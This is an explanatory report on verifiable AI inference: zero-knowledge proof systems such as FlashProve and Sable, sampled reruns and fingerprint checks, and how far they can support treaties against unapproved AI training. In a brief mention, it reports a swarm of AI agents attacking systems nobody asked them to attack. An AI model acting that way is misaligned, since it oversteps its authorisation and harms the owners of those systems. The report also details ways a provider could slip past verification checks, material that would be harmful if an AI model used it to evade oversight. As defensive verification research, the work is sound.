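# What verifiable inference can and cannot show about unapproved AI training

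## What would an agreement against unapproved AI training need to check?

Verifiable inference is any method that lets an outsider check that a stated AI model produced a stated output. Businesses want it because a customer who pays for one model wants to know that the provider hasn't swapped in a cheaper one. It also interests people who design international agreements on AI, since a state that had promised not to train certain models could use it to show other states what its computers were doing. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that regulators could use it to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Whether that would help against secret training depends on what an agreement has to check,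 which is much more than a model's output.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Given some text, the program multiplies and adds using the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a finished model in this way to produce outputs is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

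Training is computation that changes the weights. In its basic form the program predicts the next token of a text that the developer already has, and compares the prediction with the token that really follows. The size of the error is the loss, L. The program then works backwards through the model to find how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

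w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L lists those responses, one for each weight, and η sets the step size. A developer repeats the update over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning on scored tasks, use a different measure of success but still change the weights.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Checkpoints matter for an agreement because anyone who has one can continue training from it, even on other machines in another country. The same is true of a finished model, which is just the checkpoint where the developer decided to stop. Approval therefore has to apply to one exact set of weights, because even one more update produces a model that nobody has examined.

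The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, reading or writing a token takes about two FLOP for each weight the model uses, one to multiply and one to add. Training on a token takes about six, because training also works backwards through the model, which takes roughly twice as much computation as working forwards. Training a model that uses all of its 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would need about 475 years to do this at a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. Inference on about 30 trillion tokens with the same model would take as much computation, so a large total alone is not enough to tell whether a data centre was doing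 training or inference.

Proposals to limit AI training often set a threshold on the amount of computation used, measured in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a threshold for a coalition led by the United States and China, supported by chip tracking. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. A computation threshold is a crude measure, used partly because more precise ones do not work yet. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), techniques for looking inside a model are too weak to verify its inner workings reliably to another party. Computing power is easier to monitor. Large clusters of chips are easy to spot, one company (TSMC)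 makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and the computation used in frontier training runs had doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

### Three claims

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) uses two terms from cryptography for the parties to a check. The prover runs the hardware and must show that it complies with the rules, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. In a treaty between two AI powers, each state would be both prover and verifier, so each would have a reason to want checks that are strict on the other state without exposing its own secrets.

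What the prover has to show varies a great deal from one proposal to another. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's examples include where chips are, how a developer split them between training and inference, what data went into a model and whether anyone ran the promised safety tests. For an agreement against unapproved training, three claims need keeping apart:

1. The output claim: this output came from approved model M.
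2. The data-centre claim: this data centre ran only approved models.
3. The training claim: no unapproved training took place anywhere under this party's control.

The output claim concerns a single computation, and checking it is useful even without a treaty. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification, gave particular attention to proving which version of a model is running. With such a proof, an auditor could tell whether it is the version that outside testers evaluated or a modified one for which their results no longer hold. The workshop's account describes this as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

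The data-centre claim covers every computation that took place over some period in a building the verifier knows to watch, including computations nobody recorded. A data centre could use model M to answer every customer and run something else in its spare hours, and each answer would still pass verification.

A claim that a party has done no unapproved training has to cover every data centre under its control, including any it has not reported. Suppose a state opens nine data centres to monitoring and all nine pass every test, while a tenth, unreported one trains a forbidden model. The state has broken the agreement even though everything it proved about the nine is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks that rely on the location of hardware, so "under this party's control" has to include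 hardware outside the party's territory.

The training claim can be true even if the data-centre claim is false. A data centre that ran an unregistered model without changing its weights would break the rule about approved models, but it would not have trained anything. If a verifier could establish the data-centre claim for all the computing that a party controls, however, the training claim would follow. Covering all of that computing is difficult even when a state has complied, because the state can document everything its computers did but has no document showing that it has no other computers.

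An agreement that limits training needs to check the training claim. A weaker check would limit only the training that a party does where others can see it, and a party that wanted to cheat would train elsewhere. Each verification method has to be judged by which of the three claims it supports and how firmly. The most common mistake is to treat evidence for the output claim as proof of the training claim.

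Companies that build verification tools tend to focus on claims that fall between those two. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives these examples: certain chips are doing only inference, the model on them is a specific one that has passed certain tests, and a training run is following agreed code and data. Checking any of these requires the verifier to already know about the chips. Amodo is a hardware firm with its own pilot system, so it has an interest in the field's prospects, but it does not present the technology as sufficient and wants technical checks combined with intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits.

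### Why a state would ask for proof

An agreement against unapproved AI training needs proof of compliance because each party is tempted to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American AI companies as moving towards the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary, though each would lose too much by slowing down alone. States are in much the same position. Two states might prefer holding back together to racing, but each would do best if it alone raced and worst if it alone held back. If neither can see what the other is doing, racing is the safer choice for both, even if they have promised to hold back.

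Detection changes the sum. Let G be what a state gains from a violation that stays secret, C what it loses if the other side finds out, and p the probability of discovery. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) · G > p · C

or, put differently, when p is below G / (G + C). If the gain and the loss are equal, an even chance of discovery is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%. Harack mentions the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give the state that controls it a decisive and permanent military advantage. A government that believed this would set G very high, and only near-certain detection would hold it back. The sum is crude. It leaves out the harm that a reckless training run might do to the cheater itself, which is the main reason some people want a limit in the first place, and a government that took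 that danger seriously would need less deterring.

Verification also matters to a state that does not intend to cheat, because its willingness to sign depends on what it expects the others to do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a longer report from Oxford by Harack and colleagues, argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can tell who is complying. Dong describes an impasse between China and the United States in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Dong's account, China cannot separate an evaluation system built on closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them, and the United States is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has verified. Dong objects to the usual advice to rebuild trust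 first and cooperate afterwards, pointing out that Cold War arms control began before the two sides trusted each other.

States and companies are unlikely to let inspectors look at everything, though that would be the obvious way to obtain proof. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a rival who obtained them could run the model at once or train it further. Records of inference contain whatever customers typed, which may include medical histories, company plans or government business. Harack adds that states fear others will find vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information.

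Such an agreement can therefore work only if a party can prove compliance without disclosing its secrets, and cryptography can help with this. Harack describes techniques by which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Both sides can read the program line by line beforehand to check that it will pass on nothing extra, whereas a human inspector remembers what he saw. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated an exchange of this kind, in which each side had data to protect. The verifier may need secrecy as much as the prover does, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons can itself contain such knowledge. A prover who saw the test in advance could also prepare a model to pass it.

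This privacy interferes little with checking the output claim, because the prover can hide the weights and still prove what they produced. It interferes more with checking the training claim, because a verifier looking for undeclared computers wants to know about sites, power supplies and chip purchases, which are among the facts a state would most like to keep from its rivals.

### The political setting in 2026

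No binding international limit on AI training exists. In 2026 there has been a series of calls for one, or for something close to it, along with several voluntary commitments.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the number of signatures at 1,224. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, put it at more than 1,300. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signatories as saying that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this automation. Mowshowitz stresses that they asked for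 preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with access like that of employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable and proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

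Under a full halt, any large training run is a violation, so finding one proves a breach. Under a pacing agreement, some training is allowed, so a verifier must also determine whether a run it detects was approved, which proofs about inference do not show.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September several company leaders signed an accord at the White House that promises safety controls and independent audits. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and not legally binding.

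Governments met in Geneva in July for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was not meant to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists his suggested starting points as safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. These do not include a cap on training. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Barbados summit where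 Guterres made his appeal also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, by Xinhua's account, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South.

An agreement that limited training would depend above all on the United States and China. The Next Web (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States accounts for about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15%. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but that agreement does not limit training. IFP has recommended that the United States also use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

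## How can a provider prove which model produced an output?

A verifier with the provider's weights could easily check the output claim, that this output came from approved model M, by running the model on the same input and comparing the results. But no provider will hand its weights to a rival. One cryptographic alternative is the zero-knowledge proof, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes as a method for proving a statement true without revealing anything else.

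*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a toy example. Someone adds two secret numbers, publishes the total, 5, and attaches a proof that the addition program ran and gave that total. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In a proof of inference, the secret numbers correspond to the weights, the program to the model, and the total to the text the customer received.

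### The statement to be proved

Before serving anyone, the provider publishes a model commitment c, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. For an input x and an output y, it then proves this statement:

the prover knows weights w such that Commit(w) = c and F(w, x) = y

F is the exact procedure for running the model. The verifier knows c, x, y and F, while w stays secret. An agreement could include an approved-model register, which lists the commitments for the models that the parties may run, and the verifier would look up c there.

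If the model picks its tokens at random, the statement must also include a random seed that the server did not choose. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, gives the statement as y = F(W, x, r), where r is the seed.

A useful proof system has three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that passes, so a state that obeys the rules won't be falsely accused. Soundness means that a prover whose statement is false has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about w from the proof except that the statement holds. For everyday use, the proof should also be succinct, meaning that it is small and takes much less computation to check than the model takes to run. Cryptographers call a system a zkSNARK if it has all four properties and needs no back-and-forth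 between prover and verifier.

### Commit, run, prove, check

To commit to a model's weights, the provider cuts them into pieces and runs each piece through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the data changes. It then hashes those strings together in pairs and repeats this with the results until one string is left. The resulting structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last string is the core of the commitment.

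Before hashing the weights, these systems extend them with a Reed-Solomon code. The provider treats the weights as points on a polynomial curve and computes more points on the same curve. Two different curves can cross at only a few points, so changing one weight changes the encoding in most places. Sable doubles the length of the data, so the encodings of two different sets of weights agree in fewer than half of their positions. A verifier who checks a few dozen random positions will therefore notice a swap.

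Next the provider runs the model and records the trace, which is all the intermediate results between x and y. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers takes 125 billion multiplications, but a verifier can test a claimed product C = AB with only 75 million. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r, computes Cr and A(Br), and checks whether they match.

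The matrices A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8] have the product C = [19 22; 43 50]. With r = (10, 3), both Cr and A(Br) equal (256, 580). If the prover had put 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (256, 583), and the mismatch with A(Br) would reveal that the claimed product was false.

That test requires the verifier to hold A and B, and one of them contains the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, removes this requirement. The prover turns each table of numbers into a polynomial in n variables that takes the table's values when every variable is 0 or 1. A claim about a matrix product then becomes a claim that some polynomial g, added up over all 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones, gives a value v. The two sides test it like this:

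1. The prover leaves the first variable free, adds up over all the others, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v, picks a random number r₁, and fixes the first variable at r₁. The prover must now defend the claim that the remaining sum is g₁(r₁).
3. They do the same with each remaining variable. After n rounds only the value of g at one random point is in question, and the prover uses the commitment to show that value.

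If v is false, the prover has to send a false g₁ to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false g₁ and the true one almost certainly differ at a random r₁, and the prover must then defend another false claim. The chance that a false claim survives all n rounds is at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the verifier draws from. Sable draws from about 2¹²⁴ values. For a sum of a billion terms (n = 30) with d = 2, a false claim passes with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹¹⁸, and the verifier does 30 short checks instead of a billion additions.

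Some steps of a model, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve both replace these steps with lookup tables, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

The verifier doesn't have to be present while the proof is produced. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next random challenge. It can't pick a convenient challenge and then write a message to suit it, because changing the message changes the challenge. It can retry as often as it likes, however, so designers require such small error probabilities. The finished proof is a file that anyone with c, x and y can check on an ordinary processor.

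### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and describes the work in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that Meta has published.

In Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, a small component called a router sends each token to one of 128 groups of weights, the experts, and a further shared expert processes every token. Only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for any one token. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, which keeps the computation needed for the proof in line with the smaller number. It proves that the router chose correctly without revealing the choice, but it does not hide the model's architecture.

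*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, after which one H100 with 24 processor cores proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. A verifier with many proofs to check would therefore get through them faster by giving each thread its own proof than by spreading each proof over all the threads.

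A provider must replace a commitment after about 16 million requests, because each batch of proofs uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Solberg's limit of 688,127 batches gives the same total at 24 requests per batch.

According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, the speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the window, and nearly all of those belonged to the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the one that follows the prompt. When the team checked every token of a stored reply, proving took no measurably longer, and the rate was about 39 reply tokens a second. A single proof takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each.

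Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The baseline was prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt all at once. Models usually process far more tokens per second during prefill than when generating a reply, so the ratio would probably be lower for a request with a long reply.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, proved a computation by the same model, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Solberg reports results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights and uses all of them for every token.

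| | VerInf | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Hardware | one DGX Spark | one H100 | one RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 58 s alone, 9.3 s in a batch of 24 | 92.5 s |
| Size of proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB | about 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 s on 24 threads | 19 s on one core |

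杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, credits FlashProve with a 5,500-fold performance gain over earlier methods. This is almost exactly the ratio of 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark to 9.3 seconds on an H100. Some of the gain must come from the hardware, since the DGX Spark is a desktop computer and much weaker than an H100. The proof is also about 5,000 times smaller, which the difference in hardware can't explain.

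Other systems suggest how fast the field has moved. Solberg reports that zkLLM (2024) could prove an inference by a model of up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes, and that zkGPT (2025) could prove one by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had been closing the gap between proving and inference over two years. According to the workshop's account, real-time proofs of frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

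### The cost of proving a sample

Proving every reply takes 72 times the GPU time of inference, which few providers would accept, but a verifier could ask for proofs of only some replies. The added GPU time grows in proportion to the share of replies proved. Proving one in a thousand adds about 7%, or 9% at the heavier load, and proving one in a hundred adds 72%.

Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, each as long as those in the test. At the speeds above, reading them takes about 36 H100-hours. Proving a thousand of those requests takes another 2.6 H100-hours and produces about 19 GB of proofs. Proving all of them would keep more than a hundred H100s running continuously.

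The provider must not know in advance which requests it will have to prove, or it could run the approved model on those and something else on the rest. It should therefore send the verifier a fingerprint of its complete log before the verifier draws the sample. FlashProve suits this arrangement because it makes its proofs from stored records, on separate hardware, after the reply is sent. The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many replies are false and how many the verifier samples.

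The delay may be a problem for a customer, since a tampered reply can cause harm before anyone checks it. The delay matters less under an agreement between states, where finding a violation a day late is usually soon enough.

### Limits of the present systems

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, including the prompt, while frontier models accept hundreds of thousands or millions. An ordinary coding agent session would not fit. Longer texts also take more work per token, because a model compares each token with those before it, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Sable has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens, where these comparisons make up about half the work, and took 398 seconds for one such sequence.

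Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg calculates that reopening the same commitment about 20,000 times would reveal a secret model's weights. For now, the system therefore suits models whose weights are already public, which excludes most of the models an agreement would cover.

A more basic difficulty is that commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0. A server changes the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that services give different answers to the same question even when they always choose the most probable token.

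A proof needs a function that gives one definite answer. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model into one that uses only whole numbers and prove what that version does. FlashProve's integer model ranked a different token first than the 16-bit original did at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. In an example from Anthropic that 智东西 reproduces, the floating-point model gives a boiling time of 7 minutes and the integer model gives 8.

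If such disagreements were independent and occurred at 6.8% of tokens, a 200-token reply from an honest provider would match the integer model at every token less than once in a million times. So a mismatch alone is not evidence of cheating. FlashProve's option for checking whole replies accepts tokens by a looser test than greedy choice, but this also gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat.

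The provider could avoid the problem by serving customers the integer model, which Solberg says a server must do. This lowers quality somewhat. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same greedy token as the original at 86.3% of positions and is somewhat worse at predicting text. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, though, Sable's versions of the newer Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals. An agreement could reasonably require providers to accept a loss of that size for monitored services, and I expect providers would object more to the work of rebuilding their systems than to the lower quality.

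Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead leaves the service as it is. The provider commits to its deployed weights and to rules for how much rounding error each operation may introduce. After each reply, it proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation followed those rules. Song also notices a leak in the integer method. If the real service and the integer model disagree, an honest provider can't produce a proof, and that failure reveals something about values meant to stay hidden.

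Spot checks are weaker, however, because with Song's default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. Lowering that allowance to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The fast version needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet completed its zero-knowledge argument.

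Most services draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. FlashProve doesn't check the draw, and according to Solberg, a reply that the provider cut short still passes as a valid shorter reply. Sable also proves the draw and the stopping point, using a seed that depends on a number from the customer. If the provider could pick the seed, it could generate a thousand replies, send the one it liked best, and truthfully prove that the approved model wrote it.

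FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running programs match. An AI wrote the running programs from the Lean version. A fault in the verifier could make it accept a false claim. A fault in the program that makes proofs could not by itself make a correct verifier do so, but it could leak weights or stop an honest provider from proving its case. The release also includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. It agreed with the fast verifier on every test proof. A state that distrusted the fast verifier could run the slow one on some of the proofs, or write its own from the published specification.

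So far, the formal proof of zero knowledge covers only requests handled one at a time. A provider that wanted the proved guarantee would have to give up batching and work at about 17.5 tokens a second. That would raise the overhead from 72 times to roughly 450 times, or from 7% to 45% if the provider proved one request in a thousand. Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling the release "intermediate progress".

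### What the cryptography assumes

Soundness holds only while certain mathematical tasks stay too hard for the prover. FlashProve relies on a hash function called BLAKE2b and is designed for 128-bit security, so forging a proof should take around 2¹²⁸ operations.

BLAKE2b must make it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash, since a provider who could do that might prepare an approved model and a forbidden one with the same commitment. Its outputs must also be unpredictable enough that a prover can't steer the challenges it generates for itself. Security proofs usually treat the hash function as a perfect source of random answers. No real function is one, but cryptographers have long relied on this idealisation.

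Some older systems, such as zkLLM, use commitments based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Such commitments often also need a trusted setup, in which someone creates the public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy the number, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Two rival states would have trouble agreeing on who should do this. Systems built on hash functions don't need a trusted setup, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes another framework that doesn't need one. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that FlashProve is secure against quantum computers because it relies on hashing.

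Progress in AI could undermine these assumptions before quantum computers do. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks that an Anthropic model found in July, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Neither HAWK nor AES is a hash function. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the findings affect proofs of inference.

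The companies said that the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions, which is mildly reassuring about hash-based designs in general. But SLH-DSA uses the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, so the companies' statement does not cover BLAKE2b.

An agreement that relied on these proofs would need a procedure for changing the hash function. Before the old function was broken, providers would have to commit to their models again and show that each new commitment covered the same weights as the old one. After that, the old commitment would no longer tie a provider to a single model.

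## Can rerunning samples or trusting hardware do the same job more cheaply?

Rerunning a reply takes far less computing time than proving it. At FlashProve's speeds, one H100 would need nearly eight hours to prove 3,000 replies of the length tested, but only about six and a half minutes to run the model on the same text again. However, whoever does the rerunning needs the weights, and the results do not always match, even when everyone is honest. Another option is to use a chip that signs a statement of what it is running, which avoids the rerun but requires the verifier to trust the chip.

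### Drawing and rerunning a sample

Sampled recomputation means rerunning a random selection of recorded outputs to see whether the declared model reproduces them:

1. For every request, the prover records the input, the output, the model commitment, the settings and the random seed.
2. It hashes the records and sends the hashes to the verifier, so that it can't alter a record later.
3. The verifier draws some of the records at random.
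4. The prover supplies those records, and a machine that the verifier trusts checks them against the hashes and runs the declared model on them.
5. The machine compares the result with the recorded output.

The machine can read the prompt and the recorded reply together in one pass and work out which token the model should have picked at every position, instead of writing the reply again token by token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts the speedup at 3 to 10 times. Using the recorded reply also stops one early mismatch from spoiling the rest of the comparison, since two replies that differ at one token usually continue differently.

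Let q be the share of recorded outputs that are false, d the chance that one rerun exposes a false output, and n the number of outputs in the sample. The chance of exposing at least one is

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

If one output in a thousand is false and rerunning a false output always exposes it, a verifier that reruns 3,000 randomly chosen outputs has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one false output. By the earlier deterrence calculation, that would be enough to deter a state that stood to gain nine times as much from cheating as it would lose if caught.

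The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 reruns give the same assurance about a million replies as about a billion. But 0.1% of a billion is a million false replies. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of those would be 17 million. The verifier therefore has to decide how many false replies would matter and choose n accordingly. Repeating the check daily with new samples raises the chance of catching a prover who falsifies one reply in 10,000 from 26% on the first day to more than 99.9% over a month.

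The formula assumes that the draws are independent, which they may not be. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), a separate paper on exact reruns, estimates the compute needed to rerun a daily sample of 50 batches, each with 64 requests of 6,000 tokens. For a model with 100 billion active weights, this takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than three hours on one H100. If 0.1% of replies are false and they are scattered across batches, the 3,200 sampled requests should include at least one with 96% probability. If the prover gathered the false replies into whole batches, the verifier would in effect have 50 draws instead of 3,200, and the probability would fall to about 5%. Drawing single requests from thousands of different batches would solve this.

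Rinberg and colleagues assume a complete, tamper-proof log, an unpredictable choice of samples and an honest checking machine. These assumptions are reasonable for a company looking for intruders on its own servers. Under an agreement, however, the prover is the suspect and also keeps the log, and the formula covers only the outputs the prover recorded.

Anyone can rerun a sample if the model's weights are public, but if they are secret, the rerun has to happen somewhere that satisfies both sides. Cankaya's system overview proposes a sealed room in the prover's own data centre with at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three rerun the same sample, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The verifier could still get one bit of information out of the room by making its cluster give a wrong answer and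 cause a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. The room is still only a design, and the overview is a draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes.

### Why honest reruns differ

The rounding in a server's results depends on its load, the type of chip, the software version, how the provider splits the model across chips, and whether the server reads tokens all at once or produces them one by one. A fast rerun reads all the tokens at once, so it differs from the original run even on identical hardware. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, it got 80 different replies.

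Services that pick tokens at random would seem even harder to check, but a shared seed removes most of the randomness. Many servers use a method called the Gumbel-max trick. To the model's score ℓᵢ for each possible token i, the server adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how varied the replies are. It then picks the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

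The seed determines every gᵢ, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same numbers. Then only near-ties remain uncertain. A rounding difference of 0.005 can reverse the two highest totals if they are 7.312 and 7.309, but not if they are 7.312 and 6.1.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when seeds were shared. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that, even without cheating, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens mismatched in four models, and between 41% and 87% of replies contained at least one mismatch. A verifier that treated each of those replies as a violation would make more than a thousand false accusations in a sample of 3,000. It therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and how many it tolerates determines how much cheating can go undetected.

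### Checks that allow for rounding

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its tokens. The provider saves a fingerprint of the model's last internal state as it writes. Rounding disturbs small numbers most, so the fingerprint keeps only the largest ones and stores them in the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of what the full state would need. The verifier recomputes the state and checks that the differences stay below fixed thresholds. In tests on three models and thousands of replies, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never flagged an honest reply, even across different types of chip.

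Karvonen and colleagues point out two weaknesses. A single set of thresholds for all models misses smaller changes, such as some forms of quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation). More seriously for an agreement, the fingerprint shows that the approved model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A prover could have a forbidden model write the reply, then run the approved model over it and save a valid fingerprint.

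Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by using the seed to find the token the verifier would have picked at each step. The verifier then measures how far the provider's token falls below it in total score. This difference is zero for a match, tiny for a near-tie and large for a token that rounding can't explain. The verifier caps the largest differences, averages over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. The provider only has to save the ordinary log.

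The team tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. Token-DiFR distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, because a slightly altered model often still picks the same token more than 95% of the time. One short reply may therefore reveal very little. If a rerun had only a 5% chance of exposing a false reply, the verifier would need about 60,000 reruns instead of 3,000 for the same 95% assurance, unless it pooled evidence from many replies.

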